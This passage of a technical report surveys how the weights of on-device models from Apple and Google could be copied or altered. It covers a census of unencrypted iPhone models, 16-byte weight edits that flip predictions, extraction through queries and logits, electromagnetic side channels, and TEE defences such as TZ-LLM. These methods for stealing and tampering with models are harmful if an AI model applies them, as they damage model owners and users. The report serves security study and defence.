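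There are far fewer distinct models, because Apple uses many of the same files on several platforms. The researchers counted 320 model files on the virtual iPhone alone. Most of these models do one narrow job, such as producing or recognizing speech, sorting text messages, ranking search results, predicting when the owner will unplug the charger, or finding text in photos.

Their software classified 368 of the 1,137 artifacts as having readable parameters. For compiled bundles, it sampled up to 64 kilobytes from each weight file and interpreted the bytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers. It counted the file as readable if at least 95 percent of the numbers were finite and they didn't vary extremely widely. This is a sensible quick test because encrypted bytes would produce many enormous values.

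But a sample that contains only one repeated number, such as zero, also passes, although it is no evidence about the rest of the file. The researchers acknowledge that 43 of the 281 weight files that passed had such samples. Leaving those files out cuts the total by slightly more than half, from 370 to 177 mebibytes (a mebibyte is about 5 percent more than a megabyte). Thirteen of the 43 belong to the detector for Siri's wake word. The researchers elsewhere describe that model as compressed to 8 bits, so the test probably misread those files. The researchers don't give a corrected figure for the 368 artifacts.

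The count could also be too low. The test doesn't recognize weights in other formats, and 262 artifacts use some form of quantization. The researchers found no sign of encryption in any of the 687 weight files they listed, and they could use format-specific software to read many of the files that failed the test. The figure of 368 is therefore not very reliable, but the conclusion that Apple doesn't encrypt many of its small models seems sound.

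### Making compiled models usable again

Being able to read a weight file isn't enough to run the model. Apple compiles its models into bundles that its devices can run but its desktop developer tools can't open, and it provides no way to reverse the compilation. Agyemang and colleagues wrote software that recovers the weights and the description of the calculation from a compiled bundle, then rewrites both in the format those tools expect. The software also loads each rebuilt model and runs a prediction to check that it works.

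They examined 855 bundles and made 155 loadable again, 73 from the virtual iPhone and 82 from system images. Another 566 were of an older type that lacks the kind of description the software converts, but they still ran in Apple's own software. A further 123 of that type did not run. Of the remaining 11, 4 failed when making a prediction and 7 crashed the compiler.

The 82 models from system images matter more for judging the risk of theft, because the images are public and copying the models doesn't require a jailbreak or even an iPhone. The researchers ran the rebuilt models with desktop software and assumed that the results agree with those on a phone, but didn't confirm that they match exactly.

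### Changing 16 bytes

Agyemang and colleagues also altered the weights. One of Apple's models, with a weight file of only 208 bytes, predicts whether the phone should group certain events or show the most recent one. The researchers replaced four weights, or 16 bytes, with extreme values. For seven of eight test inputs, the model switched from grouping the events to showing the most recent one, with complete confidence. For the eighth, it rated both options equally likely. In another model, which predicts whether the owner will use a widget, they reversed the signs of 64 bytes of weights, and all of its test predictions changed from "not engaged" to "engaged".

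Apple's software loaded and ran the altered files. The researchers found no check of individual weight files, such as a signature or a checksum (a short value computed from a file to detect changes). Once someone suspends the seal, apparently nothing else on the device detects a changed model.

Sixteen bytes are nearly 8 percent of this file, so the experiment is poor evidence of how small a change would corrupt a language model. The researchers tested the models directly and didn't observe any part of the phone acting on a false prediction. They also needed a jailbreak that controls the startup process, and restarting the phone restored the original files. They argue that an attacker with such control could make the changes permanent, but they did not demonstrate this.

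The researchers used a jailbreak written for older iPhones whose chips have a flaw that Apple can't repair. None of those phones can run iOS 26, so the experiment doesn't give owners of current iPhones a way to do the same. The researchers recommend that Apple check each weight file when loading it, which would have caught all of their changes. The check would take little effort to add, although an attacker who controls the operating system might be able to switch it off too.

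### Apple's response, and the missing language model

Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One concerned a hand-gesture model that crashes any program that loads it. The other two concerned internal information in the model files, namely codes from Apple's build system and the address of a storage location that outsiders can't reach. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the problems crosses a security boundary. It wrote of the crash that "it only crashes your own application process". The researchers agree with this assessment.

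They didn't report the missing check of weight files, because exploiting it requires root access. None of the three reports concerned whether the weights can be read, so Apple's refusal doesn't show whether it minds people copying its models.

The study almost certainly didn't include Apple's phone language model. No large language model appears among its finds, and the 687 weight files are too small to include one. Together they take up 800 megabytes, of which at least 186 hold ordinary 32-bit numbers. That leaves at most 614 megabytes, but a model with 3 billion weights needs 750 even at 2 bits per weight. The iPhone software in the study also came from iOS 26 and earlier, so it predates the current language models.

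Apple's treatment of its small models is only weak evidence of how it treats the large one. A model that predicts charging times has little value to a competitor, so Apple may not have thought it worth encrypting. The language model cost far more to make, and Apple could encrypt it without changing the others.

### Gemini Nano on desktop disks

Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano is the clearest case of a company's language-model weights being easy for its users to access. In July 2024, when Chrome's use of Nano was still experimental, *Chrome Prompt Playground* (Willison, 2024) reported that a test version of the browser had downloaded a model file of about 1.7 gigabytes. The larger of the two original Nano models, with 3.25 billion parameters, would be about that size at 4 bits per weight.

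By the spring of 2026 the file had grown to more than 4 gigabytes. A reporter for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found it on a Mac among Chrome's other data. Rumours spread that it was spyware. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google confirmed it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and said that in February it had begun adding a setting to remove the model.

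Google's developer guide *Model management in Chrome* (2025, updated November 2026) explains how Chrome downloads Gemini Nano. The download normally starts when a web page first uses a function that depends on the model. It can also start when a page only checks whether the model is available, if Chrome's scam detection is active on a new user profile. Chrome first tests the computer's graphics processor, then downloads a version with, for example, 2 or 4 billion parameters.

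For some tasks, such as proofreading, Chrome also downloads a set of low-rank adapters, which someone who copied only the main file would miss.

Google updates the model regularly. Each update is a complete new file because too many of the weights change for a smaller update to be practical. Chrome deletes the model when the disk is nearly full or when the computer hasn't met the requirements for 30 days, but Google can't delete a copy that someone has saved elsewhere. A person who saves each version could compare them to see what Google changed.

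A thief who has the file still needs software that can read its format. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because Chrome runs the model with LiteRT-LM, which Google publishes as open-source software, and Gemini Nano is closely related to the open Gemma models. Still, no one seems to have published a reliable test of whether the current file runs outside Chrome, or reliable confirmation that any copy offered online is the real model.

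An attacker who has broken into a computer can use the model on it without taking the weights. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) examines how an attacker can do this with Chrome's copy, through the interface that Chrome offers to web pages. That interface is available from Chrome 148 on Windows, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS.

### What is known about phones

None of this proves that someone can take Gemini Nano from an Android phone. The owner of a desktop computer can normally open the folder where Chrome keeps its data, but on a phone the weights belong to the system service AICore, and the owner can't read its private files without root access. Google's developer documentation says that only a few system packages are exempt from the isolation between AICore and other software, and that changing this list requires a full system update. The documentation doesn't mention encrypting the weights.

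Someone with root access could probably read the file, as Guyomard and colleagues did with SafetyCore's model. If Google encrypts it, the attacker would have to look for the decrypted weights in memory. Many Android phones let their owners gain root access by unlocking the bootloader (the startup software), but this usually erases the phone, and some system services may then stop working. If AICore is one of them, the phone would never load the model, so there would be no decrypted weights in memory to copy.

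The evidence for iPhones is even thinner. The census included a real iPhone, but it was an old iPhone X, which can't run Apple's language model. The more recent files came from public images and a virtual device.

No published study seems to have recovered the weights of any current language model that Apple or Google ships on phones. Someone may have done so privately, since a competitor or a criminal would have no reason to publish the result and a researcher might fear legal trouble. But the evidence doesn't show that these models have already been stolen from phones.

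A thief might not need a phone, because Apple's Core Advanced also runs on Macs. Simon tested the model on a MacBook but didn't open its files, so the tests don't show whether Apple encrypts them. Mac owners have more control over their computers than iPhone owners have over their phones, and can switch off some of Apple's protections without exploiting any flaw.

Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple often puts the same small model on different kinds of device. All 22 uncompiled model files they found on the iPad, for example, were identical to those on the iPhone. If Apple does the same with its language models, one readable copy on a Mac would expose the iPhone's weights too, even if the phone protects them well.

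## Copying a model through its answers or its hardware signals

Even if a phone maker protects both the files and the working memory, so that nobody can read the weights directly, an attacker can still try to reconstruct the model. The attacker can use the model's answers to prompts, or measure the power the chip draws and the electromagnetic radiation it gives off while it computes.

### A day of answers from one phone

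Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe imitation by queries as training a surrogate M′, on prompts x and the original model's answers y, to minimize

Σ L(M′(x), y),

where the sum runs over all the collected pairs and L measures how far the surrogate is from the original's answer.

Huang and colleagues describe an attack that has already copied small models in Android phone apps. It recorded the models' inputs and outputs, then trained substitutes on these pairs. The aim was to find inputs that would fool the original model, and a rough copy can be enough for that.

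A phone's owner can do this without a cloud provider's charges, logs or account bans, but the phone is slow. Assume that it writes 20 tokens per second, which is the most that memory delivering 60 gigabytes per second allows for a 3-gigabyte model. If it never stops, it produces

20 × 86,400 = 1.73 million tokens per day,

or 5,760 answers of 300 tokens. The real number would be lower because the phone also has to read the prompts and slows down when it gets hot, and on Android AICore's quota may reduce it further. On the other hand, an attacker can use ten phones, or run Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano on a desktop computer with much faster memory.

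Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained imitations of ChatGPT on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. One phone would produce the smallest amount in about four hours and the largest in 87 days. The imitations copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters at first, but they were hardly better than the open models they started from on tasks that the collected answers barely covered. Copying a model's broad abilities would take far more data. One phone would need about 2,200 years to produce 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Apple used to distill its 2025 phone model.

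Imitating a phone model should be easier than imitating ChatGPT, because an attacker can start from an open model that is about as good, such as Gemma 4 when imitating version 4 of Gemini Nano. A model that does one narrow job in an app is also a good target, since answers collected over a few days might cover most of what it does.

### What probabilities give away

If an interface also returns probabilities, an imitator learns more from each answer. Probabilities can even reveal some of the actual weights.

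In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers, the hidden state, by a projection table W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · hidden state.

The hidden state has h numbers, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens (for example, 2,048 compared with 150,000), so every possible list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, an attacker who had seen the logits for two different prompts could write the logits for any third prompt as a weighted sum of the first two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists until every new one is a weighted sum of those already collected. This takes h lists, which together determine W except for an unknown h × h table that mixes its columns.

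Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out this attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The interface returned only the logarithms of the five highest probabilities, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which moved them into the top five next to R, the token that was normally the most likely. For each of the four, the difference between its original logit z and R's follows from the reported log-probabilities y:

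zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

If adding a bias of 20 to a token's logit puts it 7 above R's, the original logit was 13 below R's. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the complete logits for one prompt.

For OpenAI's small model ada, Carlini and colleagues found that the hidden size h was 1,024 and recovered the table for about 4 dollars, using fewer than 20 million queries. For babbage, h was 2,048 and recovering the table cost 12 dollars. They also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5, but kept the values secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the tables of those two models would cost 2,000 and 8,000 dollars, but didn't do it.

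Zhao and colleagues misleadingly list this work among attacks that copy what a model can do. The attack recovers only one table, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the layers below. In a phone model with 3 billion weights, a table for 150,000 tokens with 2,048 numbers each would contain about a tenth of the weights. The attacker would still have to find the 4.2 million numbers in the unknown mixing table. If the maker has rounded the projection table to a few bits per weight, only the right mixing table should give every weight a permitted value, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it.

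Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and by mid-2024 OpenAI and Google had both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the researchers proposed refusing requests that combine a bias with probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. They also warned that other settings, such as the temperature or a limit on how many tokens the model chooses from, might leak logits more slowly.

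On a phone, someone who controls the software that picks the next token can read the full logits. For a model with an h of 2,048, they could recover the table from slightly more than 2,048 tokens of output, which take less than two minutes to generate at 20 tokens per second. Such an attacker can usually copy the weights from memory anyway, so this matters mainly for defences that hide the weights but return the logits to ordinary software.

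### Finding weights from a chip's radiation

A chip uses slightly more power when more of its bits change, and the varying current creates an electromagnetic field that a nearby probe can pick up. If a stored number changes from 0101 to 0110, two bits change. If it changes to 1010, all four do. A neural network repeatedly updates such numbers as it adds up products:

new sum = old sum + weight × input.

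An attacker who knows the old sum and the input can calculate how many bits would change for each possible value of the weight. The attacker then measures the chip with many different inputs and checks which value best predicts the measured signals. Each measurement is mostly noise from the chip's other activity, so the method needs very many measurements.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used this method on two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots, drones and cameras. They removed the boards' heat sinks and measured the radiation with a probe and a fast oscilloscope. Their target was a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of weights.

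| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time spent measuring | 10 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Calculating 9,564 parameters at six minutes each takes 40 days, although many computers can share the work. Horvath and colleagues didn't have the computing power to extract the whole network, but thought a well-funded company or state might.

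In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), who include three of the BarraCUDA researchers, are much less optimistic about the attacker's chances. They point out that the earlier attack had two advantages. The network had random weights instead of trained ones, and the attack used the correct values of all earlier weights when it worked out the next one. In a simulation with these advantages and a similar amount of noise, they recovered 86 percent of the weights in the first layer and 76 percent in the second. With a trained network, and with errors carrying over from one weight to the next, they recovered 34 percent in the first layer and less than 2 percent in the second, even with 12 million measurements.

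Qaiss and colleagues also simulated noise-free measurements. They needed 5,000 to make a working copy of a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier. Even 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, a 21-layer image classifier, and the calculations had already cost more than $5,000. Extracting a key from the AES cipher, the usual target of this kind of attack, took fewer than ten measurements.

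The number of measurements grew exponentially with the number of layers and hardly depended on the number of weights. One reason is that a trained network gradually discards irrelevant information, so the inputs to its deeper layers vary less and reveal less about the weights. The other reason is that when the chip adds a small product to a large sum, rounding can make several different weights give exactly the same result.

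An attacker may not need to recover every layer. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took much less data than training a whole surrogate. An attacker could therefore combine hardware signals with the model's answers to copy it.

### The first attempt on a language model

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's tensor cores, which are specialized for multiplying tables of numbers. It modelled the combined power use of many parallel calculations, whereas BarraCUDA had modelled only one. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network, using about 100,000 to 300,000 measurements per weight instead of millions. It separated the weights by setting most of the inputs to zero. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because the model turns each token into a fixed list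 of numbers that the attacker can't choose freely.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, running on a desktop graphics card. They placed their antenna a metre away, behind glass. They tested one weight in each of three tables, assuming the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, and used 2 million measurements. Among 5,106 possible values, the correct one ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The radiation evidently contains information about a language model's weights, but the researchers say exploiting it from a distance isn't yet practical.

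### Recovering only the architecture

A network's structure is much easier to discover. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, on a Coral development board. They also used an electromagnetic probe and an oscilloscope, but they looked for each layer's overall pattern. For the first layer, they ran all 5,530 configurations they considered possible on the same kind of chip and picked the one whose signal matched best. They then kept that layer fixed and did the same for the next.

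The researchers tested 18 image-processing networks with 28 to 242 layers and identified 99.91 percent of the settings correctly on average. A typical error was reading a layer with 965 units as one with 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest network would take about a month. Some networks feed a layer's output into several later ones, and the researchers assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

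The attack described in NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* recovers no weights, so the paper doesn't support the announcement's claim that the team recreated a working model or a very close surrogate. An attacker would still have to train the network, which is most of the work. The result would be even less useful for copying a phone's language model, because the architecture is often public.

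### Signals from phones

The attacks on phone hardware in two recent reviews also mostly target the architecture. Huang and colleagues describe one that used a power monitor on a phone and the learned power patterns of known models to predict the architecture of an unknown one. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one that inferred a network's architecture from the timing of its operations on the Mali G52, a phone graphics processor.

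Software can read some of these signals without a probe. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *A Study on Power Side Channels on Mobile Devices*, showed that an app without special rights could use a phone's power consumption to tell which apps were running and guess the length of a password. This is far less detailed than the value of a weight, but software readings have revealed more on PCs. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that used an Intel processor's built-in power readings to recover all the parameters of a neural network inside SGX, Intel's TEE. The attack relied on ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, which many current language models don't use.

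Attackers can also exploit memory faults. Working memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware must refresh it many times per second. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh, as *JITterFlip* (2026) explains. Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on phones too. But the attacks on weights listed in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) damage the weights rather than copy them. Rowhammer can also reveal data, because whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits next to it. Kwong and colleagues used this effect in an attack called RAMBleed, but reading gigabytes of weights one bit at a time would be extremely slow.

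### Billions of weights with two bits each

An attacker who imitates a phone's language model trains a new model and never has to find the original weights, so the number of weights doesn't limit the attack. The quality of the copy depends on the prompts and the starting model. For hardware attacks, the number of weights is a serious obstacle. At BarraCUDA's five minutes per weight, 3 billion weights would take 28,500 years of calculation on one graphics card, or ten days on a million of them.

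Low precision leaves an attacker fewer possible values to test for each weight. BarraCUDA considered about 35,000 values for a 16-bit weight, whereas a 2-bit weight has only four. Some chips add four products at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which means 4.3 billion combinations at 8 bits but only 256 at 2 bits. Fewer candidates may not save much time, though, since BarraCUDA took nearly as long for an 8-bit weight, with 256 possible values, as for a 16-bit one.

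Whole-number arithmetic would also avoid the rounding that makes different weights look the same. Qaiss and colleagues left this case to future work but thought it might be easier to attack. Apple's accelerator multiplies 16-bit numbers, so it wouldn't give an attacker this advantage. Low precision doesn't make the inputs to deep layers more varied either, and Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with several tables in each. Qaiss and colleagues consider their methods unlikely to work on large language models and know of no attack that has recovered all the layers of a realistic trained network from an edge device.

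The most realistic target is a public model that a developer has fine-tuned with low-rank adapters because, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues point out, the attacker then needs only the adapters. Calculating the 131,000 weights of a single rank-32 adapter at five minutes each would take 455 days on one graphics card, or a day and a half on 300. A language model can have more than a hundred such adapters, and the attacker would still have to get usable signals from the deep layers.

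## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

An attacker who wants a language model's exact weights will usually do better to copy them from working memory than to try to recover them by measuring the chip's radiation. Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) might prevent such copying. On most phones the TEE is Arm's TrustZone, which has so far mainly handled small tasks such as managing keys.

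### Two worlds on one chip

TrustZone divides a phone into two worlds. The normal world runs Android or another ordinary operating system and all the apps. The secure world runs its own small operating system and a few trusted applications. Both worlds use the same processor cores, and a core can switch worlds only by calling a monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip.

The memory controller holds a list of up to eight memory regions that belong to the secure world, and it blocks the normal world from reading or writing them. A root user can't get around this, because everything that user runs is still in the normal world. The controller also checks requests from devices such as the NPU, which can read memory without involving the processor cores. The secure world can read all of the phone's memory.

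To protect a language model this way, a phone stores the model file encrypted and decrypts it only in secure memory. In the design by Wang and colleagues, the phone also encrypts the model's key, which only the secure operating system can decrypt. An app in the normal world sends a prompt to the trusted application and receives the answer, so it can use the model without access to the weights.

### Why a language model doesn't fit

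Phones usually reserve a fixed amount of secure memory when they start. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, offers only 32 megabytes, according to *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025). Permanently reserving the 8 gigabytes that Llama-3-8B needs at 8 bits per weight would leave too little memory for everything else. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 gigabytes of memory was using 8.8 gigabytes immediately after starting.

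The phone therefore has to take memory from the normal world when someone uses the model and return it afterwards. But each secure region must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory, and a running phone scatters its data across memory in small pages. Even if 8 gigabytes are free, other data will lie between the free pages, and the operating system has to move that data before it can assign the block to the secure world.

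The NPU poses a different problem. Photo apps and others need it, so phones assign it to the normal world at startup. The driver, the software that controls the NPU, has more than 60,000 lines of code on Rockchip's hardware, including the parts of Linux it depends on, while the entire secure operating system that Wang and colleagues used has 17,000. Copying the driver into the secure world would add a lot of code in which attackers could find mistakes. Switching the NPU between two complete drivers also takes 32 milliseconds, which is too long to repeat for each of the many jobs that make up an answer.

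Wang and colleagues first measured a simple design that takes memory for every request and doesn't use the NPU. Llama-3-8B needed 11.6 seconds to start. Freeing the memory took about 4.2 seconds, preparing the software 2.3 and decrypting the weights 0.9. Most of the rest must have gone on reading the weights from storage. Processing a 512-token prompt then took the 164 seconds mentioned earlier, so a user would have waited almost three minutes for the first word.

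### Loading one layer while computing another

TZ-LLM, a design presented at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, hides most of the startup time. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so the phone can start calculating as soon as it has the first layer and prepare the later ones in the meantime.

For Llama-3-8B, freeing memory and reading and decrypting the weights take about 9.3 seconds, or 0.3 seconds for each of the 32 layers. The NPU takes about 13 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, or 0.4 seconds per layer, so the next layer is usually ready before the NPU needs it and the user notices little of the 9.3 seconds. With a much shorter prompt, the NPU finishes each layer sooner and has to wait for data from storage. TZ-LLM also saves a snapshot of the prepared software, which avoids most of the remaining 2.3 seconds.

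The fixed order also helps keep the secure memory in one piece. The phone adds memory for each new layer at the end of the secure region. The normal operating system reads the encrypted weights into this memory, then the secure world takes it over and decrypts them, so the normal world never has access to readable weights. After the answer, the phone returns memory from the end first, so the remaining memory stays in one piece and holds the early layers, which the next request uses first.

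### Two drivers for one NPU

Wang and colleagues wrote a secure NPU driver of about 1,000 lines that does little more than start a job and detect when it has finished. The full driver stays in the normal world and continues to manage the NPU's power and job queue. When the trusted application needs the NPU, it puts an empty placeholder in that queue. Once the placeholder reaches the front, the full driver hands the NPU to the secure driver, which runs the real job and then returns the NPU.

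To hand the NPU over to the secure world, the secure driver first stops the normal world from sending it commands, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU access secure memory. If it allowed access earlier, an attacker's job could copy the weights into normal memory. The secure driver also checks that the trusted application requested each job and that the jobs run in the right order, because an attacker with root access may control the full driver.

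### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on chats, summaries and instructions for operating a phone's screen. TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76.1 to 90.9 percent compared with the simple design. It took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to produce the first token than an unprotected model that also had to load from storage, and then generated text 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. In a separate test with prompts of fixed length, the extra wait was largest for medium-length prompts.

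| Prompt | Extra wait for the first token | What takes most of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 tokens | 2.5 to 22.3 percent | Reading from storage |
| 128 tokens | 22.2 to 55.3 percent | Work on the processor cores, including freeing memory and decrypting |
| 512 tokens | 10.2 to 15.2 percent | The model's own calculation |

An unprotected model that is already in memory answers short chat messages several times sooner than one protected by TZ-LLM. TZ-LLM can reduce this gap by keeping some layers in secure memory between requests, but this leaves less memory for apps.

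The tests ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and a fast solid-state drive. A phone has different storage and gets hot sooner, so the percentages may not carry over. But Llama-3-8B at 8 bits is a much harder case than the models phone makers ship. Apple's 3-billion-weight model takes up 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight, which this board could read in about 0.4 seconds. For a model of that size, the slowdown no longer looks like a good reason to leave the weights unprotected.

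AFM 3 Core Advanced would need a different design. TZ-LLM loads all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, including those it won't use, and keeps the weights in memory while it generates text. Core Advanced would therefore need 5 gigabytes of memory for its weights, instead of the 0.25 to 1 gigabyte that is active. Because Apple's model chooses its experts when it reads the prompt, a modified TZ-LLM could perhaps load only those. Wang and colleagues leave combining their design with weights in flash to future work.

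### Hiding single pages of memory

*FlexServe*, from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does not need an unbroken block of memory. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls which pages of memory the system can reach. The hypervisor hides a page by removing it from the normal world's address table, and the secure world can then use it. On a development board with 8 of its 16 gigabytes in use, obtaining 8 gigabytes took 0.57 seconds this way, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block.

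On average, the first token arrived 2.4 times sooner than with a design that loaded layers in advance and used the NPU but still needed an unbroken block of memory. That design resembles TZ-LLM but isn't the same software, so the comparison with TZ-LLM is only indirect. The advantage disappeared when the board had plenty of free memory.

Wang and colleagues had considered hiding individual pages but decided against it. In their measurements, the additional address table slowed ordinary apps by 2 percent on average and up to 9.8 percent. It also doesn't stop other devices from reading the hidden pages directly. *FlexServe* has the hypervisor control the devices' address tables as well, and switches the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. But the memory controller still treats the hidden pages as normal memory, so a mistake in the hypervisor could expose the weights even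 if TrustZone works correctly.

### How phone TEEs have failed

Neither design protects against side channels or physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips directly. TZ-LLM reveals the size of each table and the duration of each NPU job to the normal world. Wang and colleagues argue that this could give away the model's structure but not its weights.

A more serious assumption is that the secure world has no exploitable flaws. Beniamini (2017), of Google's security research team Project Zero, pointed out that trusted applications are ordinary software, written in languages that don't prevent memory errors, and that they process data supplied by users. *Offline Model Guard* (2020) adds that TrustZone isolates these applications from each other rather weakly and that each additional one gives an attacker more code to target. A language model would be a large addition, and it would process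 whatever text the attacker typed.

Researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure world of real phones. Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 1* (2021) introduces a series on exploitable flaws in the secure operating system of Samsung's Galaxy S10. Samsung fixed these flaws at the end of 2019. Quarkslab's *A Deep Dive Into Samsung's TrustZone (Part 3)* describes an attack that starts with one flawed trusted application and is meant to reach the monitor's privilege level.

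New flaws still appear. Tenable's *CVE-2025-47366* (2026) lists a high-severity cryptographic flaw involving Qualcomm's TrustZone software, published in February. stack.watch's *PROCA trustlet* (2026) lists a September flaw that lets a privileged attacker write outside the intended memory of a Samsung trusted application. Both notices concern the layer that would have to protect a model, but neither shows that an attacker could have read one.

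An attacker who owns the phone can also disturb its hardware. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports such an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a recent chip in many Android phones. The researchers applied electromagnetic pulses to the chip as it started, which let them run their own code at its highest privilege level, above both worlds. Between 0.1 and 1 percent of attempts succeeded, and at about one attempt per second, the attack took a few minutes. MediaTek replied that such attacks are "out of scope" for a consumer chip. Ledger has an interest in showing that phones are unsafe because it sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, but MediaTek didn't dispute the result.

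Ledger's team also found a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a USB cable. According to The Defiant's *Ledger Uncovers Security Vulnerability That Could Affect 25% of Android Phones*, the team connected a Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and, within 45 seconds, recovered its PIN and decrypted its storage. The attack obtained the root keys behind the phone's disk encryption before Android started. If a model's key depended on the same root keys, an attacker might be able to decrypt the model on another computer without running it.

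None of these attacks targeted a language model, but they matter because a thief can choose which phone to attack, and can buy an old one that has a broken TEE and no longer gets updates. The maker could withhold new models from phones with known flaws, but this would also take the feature away from honest owners.

### What phones on sale use

For Gemini Nano, Google describes only AICore's software isolation, which doesn't require a TEE. But Google has been developing an alternative to TrustZone for Android, called protected virtual machines. Each behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor called pKVM prevents Android from reading its memory. *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes TrustZone as "too privileged and fragmented to use" and lists protecting machine-learning models among the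 intended uses of the virtual machines. TrustZone is fragmented because phones run different secure operating systems. *The Road to Qualcomm TrustZone Apps Fuzzing* (Makkaveev, 2019) found Qualcomm's on Pixel, Xiaomi and many other phones, and Trustonic's on Samsung devices for Europe and Asia.

pKVM has since passed a demanding security evaluation. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* says that the certificate covers resistance to skilled and well-funded attackers with inside knowledge, and that many TEEs have a lower certificate or none. It mentions AI on the device as a workload that Android can now support. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* lists protected KVM among several technologies that safeguard personal data for features such as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions unprompted. Both statements are about the user's data. A protected virtual machine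 could hide the weights as well, but Google doesn't say that it runs Gemini Nano in one.

A language model in a virtual machine would also need access to an accelerator. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe ASGARD, a 2025 design that gives a protected virtual machine on existing Android phones direct access to an accelerator. But according to *FlexServe*, such a machine needs memory for a second operating system and slows the phone slightly even when the model is idle.

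Samsung and Qualcomm supply much of the hardware on which a protected Android model would run. According to *FlexServe*, existing phones always leave the NPU in the normal world. That would rule out running a whole language model on the NPU inside TrustZone on any maker's chip, but the claim is a general remark, not the result of a product survey. Wang and colleagues examined Qualcomm's published Linux driver and concluded that a small secure driver could work on Qualcomm's hardware too.

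Apple already runs one small model in protected hardware. It says that Face ID compares faces on a protected portion of the Neural Engine, within the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Apple also says that the enclave encrypts its memory and, since the A14 and M1 chips, has had a second key for data it shares with that part of the Neural Engine. But *Apple Neural Engine Internal*, a 2021 talk at Black Hat Asia, reported that the enclave's firmware contained the key to Face ID's encrypted weights.

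*A brief history of Mac enclaves and exclaves* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2024) reports that the protected portion of Apple's Neural Engine was once separate hardware but is now a secure mode of the main engine, and that Macs apparently don't use it. Apple therefore has more of the necessary hardware than most Android makers, but it is unclear whether Apple uses any of it for language models.

The best hint comes from exclaves, isolated components that Apple has been moving out of reach of its main operating system. *Beyond XNU* (2026), a RECON conference talk, describes them on current iPhones and Macs. In early 2025, a Mac's startup log still showed no exclaves for the Neural Engine, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025). But *Security and isolation*, part of the reverse-engineering ANE Guide, says that Neural Engine programs load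 and run inside an exclave on the newer M5 chip. This doesn't establish that the weights are hidden, because the main operating system may still read the model file and hold a copy before the exclave receives it. The finding also concerns a Mac chip rather than a phone chip.

### Arm's newer architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes several of TrustZone's limitations. It adds a realm world for protected virtual machines and a root world for the firmware that manages the other worlds. A table assigns every page of memory to one of the four worlds, and the hardware checks this table at each access, so a model no longer needs a contiguous block of memory. Realms and the secure world can't read each other's memory, so a flaw in a Samsung trusted application, for example, would not expose a model in a realm. An attacker who controlled the root world could still read the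 model.

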